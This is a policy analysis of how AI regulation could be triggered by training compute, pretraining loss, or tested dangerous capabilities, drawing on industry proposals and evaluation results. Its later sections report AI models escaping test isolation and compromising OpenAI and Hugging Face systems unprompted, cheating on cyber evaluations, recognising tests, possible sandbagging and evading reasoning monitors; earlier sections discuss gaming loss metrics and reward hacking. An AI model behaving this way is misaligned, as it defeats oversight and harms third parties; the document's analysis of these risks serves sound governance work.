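10^27 matches an outside estimate for Anthropic's Mythos, but it doesn't describe the frontier as a whole well. McCandlish's disclosure four days later puts most of the year's Claude models less than tenfold above the proposed threshold. Nesov's working figure for Fable 5 is 3 × 10^26, or 30 times the threshold.

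Sacks has a stronger case about small companies. Renting the chips for 10^25 FLOP cost about $7 million in 2024. If the price keeps halving every two years, it will fall below $1 million by 2030, and many startups will be able to afford it. This reverses the argument of Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, which in 2024 defended thresholds as the best tool for reducing the burden of regulation. Anthropic's size test would exempt most startups. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* predicted that the June proposal would cover only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and possibly Meta. Whether Sacks is right about small developers therefore depends mostly on whether a final bill keeps the size test.

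For the models that compute thresholds miss, such as Kimi K2 and V4-Flash, 10^25 is still too high.

### A threshold that moves

A fixed threshold covers more models every year. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecast that between 103 and 306 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 would exceed 10^26. For a relative threshold that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, its median forecasts were steady at 14 to 16 new models a year. That is close to the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues wanted.

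A relative threshold solves the problem of how many models are covered but may still cover the wrong ones. If Mythos took 10^27 FLOP to train, the threshold would now be 10^26, and most of the Claude models released in 2026 would fall below it. A single training run of 10^28 FLOP would raise the threshold enough to exclude nearly all current models, even if the new model were as disappointing for its size as GPT-4.5.

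Developers would also need to know the size of the largest training run, which companies usually keep secret. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* lists the state's criteria for revising its definitions. These criteria favour simple rules that developers can apply to themselves before training, so a threshold that depends on a competitor's secret figure does badly on them.

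Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, a 2024 newsletter article, describes a dilemma for anyone updating a threshold. Regulators have to raise it as compute gets cheaper, to spare the smaller companies that would otherwise cross it, but they also have to lower it as algorithms improve, because developers can then reach the same capability with less compute.

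The two adjustments diverge quickly. If the price of compute halves every two years, a threshold that stays at the same cost has to rise by a factor of √2 a year. A threshold that stays at the same capability has to fall by a factor g, the yearly gain from better algorithms. After t years, the gap between them is:

(√2 × g)^t

After two years, a threshold of 10^25 FLOP would have to rise to 2 × 10^25 to correspond to the same training cost. To correspond to the same capability, it would have to fall to 1.4 × 10^24 if the compute needed for that capability shrinks by a factor of 2.7 a year, or to 2.8 × 10^23 if the factor is 6. At the faster rate, matching a model that cost $7 million to train would cost about $100,000 two years later. Better accounting can't remove this conflict, because small developers do become able to train what was once a frontier model.

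California's legislature tried both a falling and a rising compute threshold in SB 1047. Pistillo and Villalobos record that a draft from May 2024 covered models trained with enough compute to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 FLOP. That threshold would have fallen as algorithms improved. The final bill used the $100 million cost test, which makes the threshold rise as the price of compute falls. At Heim and Koessler's price, $100 million bought 1.4 × 10^26 FLOP in 2024 and would buy twice as much two years later.

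Lowering a threshold also becomes impractical eventually. *The Closing Window* warns that control through compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model. For comparison, one Nvidia A100, a data-centre chip, performs about 10^22 FLOP in a year at peak speed. A threshold that starts at 10^25 FLOP would reach that level in just under four years if it fell sixfold a year, or in about seven if it fell 2.7-fold a year. The fall may take longer if, as Gundlach and colleagues found, algorithms improve more slowly at small scales.

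### Rules for inference

Pistillo and Villalobos propose converting unusually heavy inference into an equivalent amount of training compute and adding it to the total. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the normal inference compute is usually equivalent to using about 100 times the training compute. In mathematics and programming, using 100,000 to 1 million times the normal inference compute can be equivalent to using 1,000 to 10,000 times the training compute. In their example, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP and given about 1,000 times the normal inference compute counts as 10^26 FLOP.

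This would put V4-Flash above the EU threshold, along with much weaker models. Qwen3-8B, trained with 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP, would count as 1.7 × 10^26 if a user gave it 1,000 times the normal inference. Its counted compute would then exceed that of most Claude models released in 2026. Pistillo and Villalobos expect enforcement to be difficult for mathematics and programming, where the conversion could bring hundreds of models into scope.

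A two-level threshold would avoid the conversion. The law would cover any model above the upper level, but it would cover a model between the levels only when someone runs it with a large inference budget. Ord's rule of thumb could help set the levels. With levels at 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP, it implies that V4-Flash would need about seven times the usual inference to match a model at the upper level. But DeepSeek doesn't control how people use a model they have downloaded, so the duty would have to fall on whoever runs it. If the law assumed that every model is run with a large inference budget, the lower level would become the only threshold, and Qwen3-8B would be above it.

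Governments could also regulate inference directly. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari reviews twenty ways of doing so, grouped into monitoring, verification and enforcement. For example, cloud companies could identify customers and keep records of their use. Ansari rates each method from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and finds that fifteen of the twenty have technical components already in commercial use. The rating means only that the components exist. A second rater checked seven ratings, agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

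The methods work best when the company hosting the model cooperates and the user has limited skill. Ansari found none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. Fine-tuning can remove safeguards inside a model, though controls on the platform around it may remain. Checking individual requests intrudes on users' privacy much more than checking a training run does.

The amount of computation is a poor warning sign here. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, so processing 50 million tokens, the largest budget in AISI's hacking tests, takes about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, excluding the work of comparing tokens with one another. One A100 could do this in about 70 minutes at peak speed. A cloud company that looked only for unusually large jobs would miss this one. It would have to examine what the customer was doing, and a customer could spread the work over several accounts.

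Even that is possible only while someone else hosts the model. *The Closing Window* estimates that a frontier model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. At 16 bits per parameter, DeepSeek's V4-Flash takes up about 570 gigabytes and fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips. A user with such a server doesn't need a cloud company, so a rule meant to cover that use would have to apply before DeepSeek publishes the weights.

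## Pretraining loss as a trigger

To correct a FLOP count for better methods, a regulator has to estimate how much compute each method saves. Pretraining loss makes that estimate unnecessary, because it measures how well the finished base model predicts text, however the developer trained it. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies use loss to set common limits on their most advanced models. A regulator could use the same measure as a trigger, so that duties apply once a model's loss falls below a certain level.

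### From probabilities to perplexity

Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Suppose a model gives "really" a probability of 2% after "I", "like" 20% after "I really", and "chocolate" 5% after "I really like". The loss, also called cross-entropy, is the average of the negative natural logarithms:

L = −(ln 0.02 + ln 0.2 + ln 0.05) / 3 ≈ 2.84

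Perplexity is e^L, here about 17, which means that on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 17 equally likely tokens. If a better model gave "chocolate" a probability of 40% and kept the other words' probabilities the same, the loss would fall to 2.15 and the perplexity to about 8.6. OpenAI calls the loss log-perplexity because it is the logarithm of perplexity.

OpenAI measures loss on its own private code. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) reports losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. Code is fairly predictable, so GPT-4's perplexity on this test is only about 2.5.

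### Sparsity, better algorithms and distillation

Two models that predict text equally well have the same loss, even if one took far less compute to train. Tian and colleagues trained a dense model and a sparse one that used about a seventh of the compute and finished with a slightly lower loss. A FLOP threshold set between their compute totals would cover only the dense model, while a loss trigger would treat the two almost identically.

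The same is true of much larger models. DeepSeek-V3 falls below the EU compute threshold and Llama 3.1 405B falls above it, but they predicted text almost equally well. A loss trigger at 0.55 bits per byte would cover both.

Pretraining loss reflects the benefit of distillation only if the distillation happens during pretraining. A student that predicts text better after learning to match a teacher's probabilities has a lower loss, so nobody has to trace the teacher's compute. DeepSeek's R1 students learned from R1's written answers after pretraining, so their pretraining loss does not reflect what they gained. Qwen2.5-32B has the same pretraining loss whether a developer leaves it unchanged, trains it with reinforcement learning or fine-tunes it on R1's answers.

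Longer reasoning at the time of use doesn't reduce perplexity either, according to OpenAI's post as overfeed.news summarises it.

### The proposal for common limits

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most modern AI techniques use an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a model to predict, or equivalently compress, a very large body of data. On this view, new and surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction. OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics at a log-perplexity of about 0.76. Pachocki expects further transformative abilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but does not know what they will be.

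*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the proposal at length. Developers would commit to not crossing a limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. They would agree in advance on a concrete milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Further limits would follow. The limits would be based on perplexity "and other measurements", and the proposal does not set the first limit.

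According to 机器之心's summary, Pachocki favours loss because it is a single number that covers a broad range of abilities and does not reach a maximum the way benchmark scores do. Developers can also use it to anticipate abilities that nobody has a test for, and can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

A legal trigger would be less drastic than such a limit, because crossing it would impose duties such as testing rather than stop development. But a regulator would still have to choose a level, with little evidence to guide the choice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki acknowledges a related difficulty, that perplexity is detached from evaluations a company can act on.

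### The acceleration in 2026

OpenAI published the losses of 13 models with the proposal. Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation group METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses by release date, leaving out an unreleased OpenAI model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast. 机器之心 reports that METR's range for the speed-up is roughly four to ten times.

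If loss falls at the newer rate, an annual review would be too slow to adjust a trigger in time. The latest released model, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a loss of 0.761, and the unreleased one has a loss of 0.732. Going from 0.732 to 0.70, the start of Pachocki's range, would take about two and a half months at the newer rate and about 17 months at the older one.

The shape of OpenAI's curve may partly reflect how the company measured it. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects a measurement artefact and that OpenAI admits its test contains little data. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected the published figures for this. Newer models may also be better at predicting code because developers now put more code in the training data.

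Anthropic's losses, published on 4 December, show a much smaller acceleration. According to 机器之心, the loss fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or about 0.018 a year. It fell from 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026 to 0.225 for Anthropic's best internal model in November, or about 0.043 a year, about 2.4 times the earlier rate. The sevenfold figure describes OpenAI's models on OpenAI's code, and pretraining across the industry may have sped up by less.

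OpenAI's curve was nearly flat before 2026. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses, although they are almost three years apart. A trigger set in 2023 at 0.90, just below GPT-4's loss, would have missed OpenAI's first reasoning models.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's pretraining losses in a reply to Pachocki. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, and considers it a much better guide to capability than total training compute. But he objects to using it as the basis for a limit.

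#### Reinforcement learning

The first objection is that a model can improve greatly after pretraining while its loss stays the same. The table shows 机器之心's figures for loss and for scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the same figures, slightly rounded.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
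| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The two companies use different test data and units, so an OpenAI loss can't be compared with an Anthropic one.

o3 scores 22 points higher than GPT-4o on the capability index at almost the same loss. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of that gain to reinforcement learning, though o3 also reasons for longer before answering. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 on OpenAI's code but scores 12 points lower on the index, so a trigger set at a loss of 0.89 would cover GPT-4.5 and miss the more capable o3.

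A trigger based on pretraining loss misses reinforcement learning, which most legal FLOP counts include. If a developer uses as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, the FLOP count doubles but the pretraining loss stays the same.

Kaplan concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on a model's capability but not an upper one. If so, a regulator could treat a low loss as a reason to examine a model, which could bring DeepSeek-V3 into scope alongside Llama. Exempting a small model like Qwen3-8B because of its high loss would be riskier, because another developer could later improve it through reinforcement learning.

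#### Making loss look worse

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could raise the measured loss without making the final product worse. They could change how they reduce the learning rate at the end of pretraining, add other training objectives, replace next-token prediction with a method such as text diffusion, or measure loss on text formatted differently from the training data. Customers don't pay for low pretraining loss, so a company loses almost nothing by raising it. The company could lower its score on a capability index only by selling a worse product or lying about the results.

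*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. The model gives some tokens a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite, but it could still be extremely capable.

A milder version would be harder to notice. Suppose one token, such as a line break, makes up 5% of the test text, and a base model gives it a tenth of the probability it should. The model's loss rises by about 0.115 (0.05 × ln 10). That would raise the loss of OpenAI's unreleased model from 0.732 to about 0.85, well above GPT-6.2 Astra's. A little further training might undo the change.

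Larsen and colleagues think auditors might catch such tricks by reading the training code and data, and by training the model further to bring out any ability the company had hidden. Cases with a legitimate explanation are harder. For example, a company might train its model to predict several tokens at once because that works better, with higher loss as a side effect.

In the comments on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argued that it must be easy to raise perplexity while barely harming useful abilities. Davidmanheim agreed that deliberate sabotage would be simple, but thought most other plausible measures were even easier to manipulate.

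#### More reinforcement learning

The third objection is that a limit on loss could change how companies train their models. Kaplan expects them to train smaller base models and then apply much heavier reinforcement learning, possibly with some ordinary next-token prediction hidden inside it. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks with automatic scoring. If the scoring in even one is faulty, intense training can teach the model to pursue the score at the expense of what its developers wanted.

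As evidence, Kaplan compares four Claude models that went through post-training at around the same time. 机器之心 gives their scores on an automated test for misaligned behaviour, where lower is better: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Those built on larger and stronger base models behaved better.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 showed the most awareness that it was being tested and may have behaved better for that reason. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because Anthropic would have to train the same base model with different amounts of it to do so.

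OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors also improve.

Developers would have less incentive to switch methods under a trigger than under a limit, because they could cross the trigger and accept the duties. The incentive would be strongest for a developer just short of the trigger, who could stop pretraining early and make up the lost capability with reinforcement learning.

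### How quickly a fixed loss goes out of date

Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much models improve through everything except better pretraining. The analysis, from November 2026, covers 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov measured each base model's log-perplexity and fitted a linear formula:

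capability = a + b × log-perplexity + c × release date

Capability here is the finished model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The coefficient c, the yearly gain among models whose base models predict text equally well, was 6.9 points (95% confidence interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight reasoning models as a group gained 13.3 points a year, so improvement at fixed perplexity was 52% as fast (35% to 75%). The formula fits well, with an R² of 0.90.

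Ivanov computed perplexity on three mixtures of text: web pages, code and miscellaneous data. All the text was newer than the models' training data. The choice of mixture made little difference to the result, which suggests that OpenAI's use of code is not a serious flaw by itself.

If the estimate holds for closed models, a limit on loss could at most halve the pace of progress. Ivanov is unsure whether it holds, especially if a limit left post-training and inference as the only ways to improve. The sample also includes only reasoning models released after the first ones appeared, so it leaves out the largest known gain of this kind. OpenAI went from GPT-4o to o3 in about a year, and the 22-point gain at nearly constant loss was more than three times Ivanov's yearly rate.

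The 52% means that models exactly at a loss threshold become steadily more capable. A FLOP threshold has the same problem to a similar degree. By Ho and colleagues' estimates, capability at fixed compute rose about 54% as fast as that of the most capable models. The two studies cover different models and periods, so the close match may be a coincidence. If pretraining methods have improved faster in 2026, as OpenAI's pretraining losses suggest, a FLOP threshold is now going out of date faster than before.

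### What a regulator would need

A trigger that applies to all developers requires a common test text, which has to be secret. A model that has seen a passage in training can predict it from memory, which lowers its loss without making it more capable. OpenAI tests on its own code for this reason. *GPT 4.5*, a page of notes on that model, quotes OpenAI staff who call the company's codebase "a very good held out" test set because they know it is not public. A regulator can't ask competitors to use OpenAI's code, but Larsen and colleagues think a third party could make a shared data set fairly easily.

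The regulator would need to replace the text from time to time, because each test risks exposing it to the developer. A new text might be easier or harder to predict, so the regulator would have to run some older models on both texts and adjust the trigger. The average loss also depends mostly on common words and phrases, so a model could gain or lose specialised knowledge about pathogens while its loss hardly changed.

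The next requirement is a unit that doesn't depend on the tokenizer. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-byte passage equally well, with a total loss of 200. One splits it into 250 tokens and has a loss of 0.80 per token, and the other splits it into 320 and has a loss of 0.625. Dividing by the length of the passage removes the difference:

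bits per byte = total loss / (number of bytes × ln 2) = 200 / (1,000 × 0.693) ≈ 0.29

Both models get the same result. DeepSeek used this unit to compare V3 with Llama, and Ivanov also corrected for tokenizers, so the adjustment is routine.

Measuring the loss takes little compute, but access is harder to arrange. Running a million tokens through DeepSeek-V4-Pro takes about 10^17 FLOP, roughly a hundred-millionth of its pretraining compute. The regulator needs the base model, as it was before post-training, and the probability it gives to each token of the test text. Companies often release only the finished model, and Ivanov could include only models whose base versions were available. Either somebody independent has to run the test inside the company, or the company has to hand over a model it may never have meant to release. Kaplan supports placing outside evaluators within AI companies,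 with access similar to an employee's.

Developers can forecast loss from small training runs, so they could notify a regulator in advance, as they do with FLOP. Loss would be harder for outsiders to check than FLOP. Cloud billing records can support a FLOP count, but they can't confirm a loss until the base model exists and its developer lets outsiders test it.

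## Triggers based on tested capability

Training compute and pretraining loss are both indirect evidence of what a finished model can do. A regulator could instead test for a dangerous ability and impose duties on the developer of any model that has it, whatever the model's architecture, teacher model or training compute. AI companies already use capability levels as triggers in their own safety frameworks. The nearest legal equivalent is the EU's power to designate a model under Annex XIII, which sets no fixed level of ability.

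### Capability, risk and general benchmarks

A capability threshold is a model ability, such as giving workable instructions for acquiring a biological weapon, that triggers a requirement for extra safety measures. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, distinguish this from a risk threshold, which limits how likely and how severe a harm may be. A risk threshold might, for example, cap the number of percentage points by which a model may raise the chance of criminals causing a given amount of damage.

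Other industries set numerical limits on acceptable risk. In American aviation, a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should have a probability of at most one in a billion per flight-hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public above one in 10,000 per plant-year is unacceptable.

Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle, because regulators ultimately want to limit harm. But estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for regulators to base decisions on them alone. Testers can measure a model's abilities more easily than its risk, so Koessler and colleagues recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds.

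Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a government will accept one extra successful attack per century and expects 50 groups to attempt one each year. A model may then raise each group's chance of success by at most:

1 / (100 × 50) = 0.0002, or 0.02 percentage points

Experts would identify the abilities that could raise the chance by that much, and those abilities would become the capability threshold. If 500 groups were likely to try, the acceptable increase would be ten times smaller and the threshold would have to be lower, even for the same model. In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly considered whether an ability could lead to severe harm and gave little attention to how likely that harm was, which can make a threshold too strict.

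General benchmarks such as GPQA Diamond rank models, but a given score does not correspond to a specific harm. They can still help a regulator choose which models to test for dangerous abilities. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks hacking ability increasingly emerges as a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy.

### From a named ability to a duty

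A working trigger needs five things, and OpenAI's rule for cyberattacks illustrates them:

1. An ability. One way for a model to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level is to devise and carry out a novel attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.
2. A test, such as a simulated company network for the model to break into.
3. Elicitation. Testers turn off the model's refusals, give it tools and allow it enough tokens to show the most it can do.
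4. A pass mark, such as one success in ten attempts.
5. A duty, such as adding safeguards before release.

OpenAI's definition has no numerical pass mark. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objects that the framework contains almost nothing about the tests. A company can use its judgement to settle a doubtful result, but a law needs to be more precise because the developer and the regulator may disagree about whether a model has passed.

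Tests vary in cost and in how closely they resemble the harm. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes three approaches. The cheapest compares a new model's benchmark scores with those of a model already considered safe. If the new model scores consistently lower, the developer can usually stop testing. A bottleneck assessment tests for a skill that experts think most attackers lack, such as carrying out laboratory procedures. A threat simulation covers much of an attack. In biology, for instance, novices could attempt a harmless imitation of the process with and without the model, and testers would compare their success rates.

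The table summarises the cyber and biological levels in three companies' frameworks. The OpenAI levels come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

| Framework | Biological ability | Cyber ability |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | Gives people with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat | Removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets |
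| OpenAI, Critical | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the production process without human help | Develops zero-day exploits of all severity levels for many hardened critical systems, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets |
| Anthropic, October 2024 version | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make and use a weapon | No formal threshold |
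| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Helps attackers with low or medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

A zero-day exploit uses a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about. Google DeepMind's levels refer to expected harm, so they are partly risk thresholds, while OpenAI's mostly describe what a model can do.

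OpenAI requires safeguards before release for a model at its High capability level, and also during development for a model at its Critical level. A company can act before it is sure which level a model has reached. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that preliminary tests could not rule out the Critical level for cyber capability, so it strengthened its testing of safeguards and security. OpenAI later reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that tried to get forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

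### The Zero Energy test

The strongest public evidence that a model has reached one of these levels comes from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated company network that AISI built with the security firm SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its design. AISI planted a weak route for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one.

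*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a test network with separate corporate, management and research systems, endpoint protection, and signed or encrypted internal traffic. The model started on a computer that could reach the network but had no login details. It had to take control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled password of their main administrator account. AISI gave it this goal and no further guidance.

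| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The median GPT-6.2 Astra run used 73.1 million tokens. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). Both Astra models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier networks.

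Several conditions made the attack easier than a real one. AISI had turned off the models' cyber safeguards, and no security team was watching the network or responding. A set of Windows protections was off because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked the latest security updates. A router error also let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. But the lack of internet access made the attack harder, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which left fewer ways in but also less to explore.

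#### What it means for the Critical rating

AISI concluded that the results support OpenAI's Critical rating for both Astra models. The results are most relevant to the criterion about novel attacks on hardened targets. The result on this network is hardly in doubt, because if GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate were 78%, it would succeed 12 times in a row only about 5% of the time. But OpenAI's definition refers to hardened targets in general, and AISI tested only one network, where the models had an unintended head start.

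The criterion about zero-day exploits has less support. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* tested the earlier Astra model on finding zero-day flaws in real software and hardware. The model solved 63% of Easy challenges, 30% of Medium and 39% of Hard, but no Elite challenges. OpenAI's definition requires a model to meet only one of the two criteria, so these results do not contradict the rating.

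AISI's result did not trigger OpenAI's Critical rating. Constantin reports that AISI's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra ended on 13 November and that OpenAI assigned the rating in its system card on 17 November, two weeks before AISI published. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI released the model with tighter safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for approved security users.

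### American action without a FLOP threshold

In June 2026, the US government began intervening in the release of advanced models without using a FLOP threshold. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement.

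On 12 June, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Lawfare article calls the result a licensing system in practice.

*AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August the White House had announced a framework for evaluating advanced AI capabilities but decided not to publish it. In November, The Information reported that the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework.

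These actions show that a government can respond to particular models quickly, without waiting for an estimate of their training compute. But if the criteria are secret, developers can't tell in advance whether their models will meet them, and outsiders can't check whether the government treats companies consistently, as both could with a published FLOP threshold.

Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that the biosecurity organisation received access on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before release. But thirty days is much too short to build a test like Zero Energy, which took AISI five months.

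### Choosing which models to test

A capability trigger needs a way to decide which models to test. Koessler and colleagues, like Heim and Koessler, would use a compute threshold for this. But then nobody would have to test a sparse or distilled model that falls below the threshold.

Testing every plausible model would close much of this gap, and automated tests are cheap enough to make that realistic. Runs in AISI's earlier hacking tests cost about $10 on average, so one attempt at each of 100 tasks would cost about $1,000 per model. Kumar and Manning's highest forecast for the end of 2028 is 306 models above 10^25 FLOP, which would cost about $306,000 to screen. Models that did well would then need repeated runs, expert examination and perhaps trials with human novices, which cost far more.

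A regulator can test open-weight models and publicly sold models without the developer's help, but it needs that help to test models that are unreleased or used only inside a company. For those, it still needs a rule that makes developers report a model before anyone has measured its abilities. That rule could be based on training compute or forecast loss.

### Results that come after training

By the time a developer can test a finished model, someone could steal its weights, and the company's staff may already be using it. A compute threshold can apply earlier, because a developer can estimate compute before pretraining starts.

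Testing can also cause harm. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes internal cyber tests in which models with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. They also compromised systems belonging to Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to attack. During a routine AISI cyber test, AI agents acted against real people and organisations without permission. Security rules therefore have to apply before the tests that establish how dangerous a model is.

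Developers can get some warning by testing unfinished versions of a model. The Frontier Model Forum also suggests measuring perplexity on scientific or technical text during training. But an early version may perform badly only because it has not had post-training, so a low early score doesn't justify an exemption.

### Weak elicitation and uncertain failures

A model may fail a dangerous-capability test because it lacks the ability or because the testers did not bring it out. On Zero Energy, at least half of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs used 73.1 million tokens or more. A limit of 50 million, which AISI used in its March 2026 study of larger token budgets, would have stopped those runs before they succeeded. AISI says GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed every time, might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

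Even with good elicitation, failures are weaker evidence than successes. If a model fails n independent attempts in a row, the highest success rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

After 12 failures, p is about 22%, so the model might still succeed once in five attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 1% would take about 300 failures in a row. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost, 300 runs on Zero Energy would cost about $50,000, which a large developer can easily afford. Repeated runs don't help if every run shares the same flaw, such as poor tools.

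A regulator could reverse the burden of proof, so that duties apply unless the developer can rule the ability out. OpenAI effectively did this with GPT-6 Astra. This approach misses fewer dangerous models but imposes duties on more harmless ones, especially when the tests are too easy to distinguish the two.

A pass mark can be based on a model's best result or on its consistency. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right across repeated tries and close variants of a question. For hacking, a trigger should usually depend on the best result, because an attacker can often try again after a failure. Consistency matters more when each attempt is slow and expensive, as in much laboratory work.

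Experts' difficulty labels aren't a safe basis for a pass mark either. In Irregular's tests of real systems, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% of Easy challenges, 15% of Medium ones and 17% of Hard ones. A rule that applied to any model able to solve Hard challenges would rely on an order of difficulty that these results don't show.

### Models that recognise tests

According to passages quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Models can also learn about their testers. When AISI ran the open-source agent OpenClaw in an isolated environment, the agent identified AISI by name despite countermeasures and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

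A model that recognises a test might deliberately perform badly, which researchers call sandbagging. A dangerous model could look harmless this way, but recognising a test doesn't give a weak model the ability to break into a network. Test recognition therefore casts much more doubt on a failure than on a success. GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes on Zero Energy remain evidence of ability whether or not it knew the network was a simulation.

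Models can pass capability tests by cheating. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. If a model gets the answer from a flaw in the test software, its score may be poor evidence of the ability the test was meant to measure. Testers have to read records of what the model did before they can rely on a pass, and a developer facing legal duties would have good reason to demand those records.

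### Tests that become too easy

AISI expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but two models solved it the first time AISI used it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks leading models could complete with 80% reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. In November 2025, AISI had estimated a doubling time of eight months. At the faster rate, task length would more than double in the five months needed to build another Zero Energy.

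A test also becomes less precise when models solve its hardest tasks. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6 could complete software tasks that take a person about 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker said that adding or removing a single task might have changed the estimate to 8 or 20 hours. If a law had set its threshold at 16 hours, that one task could have decided whether the law applied to the model.

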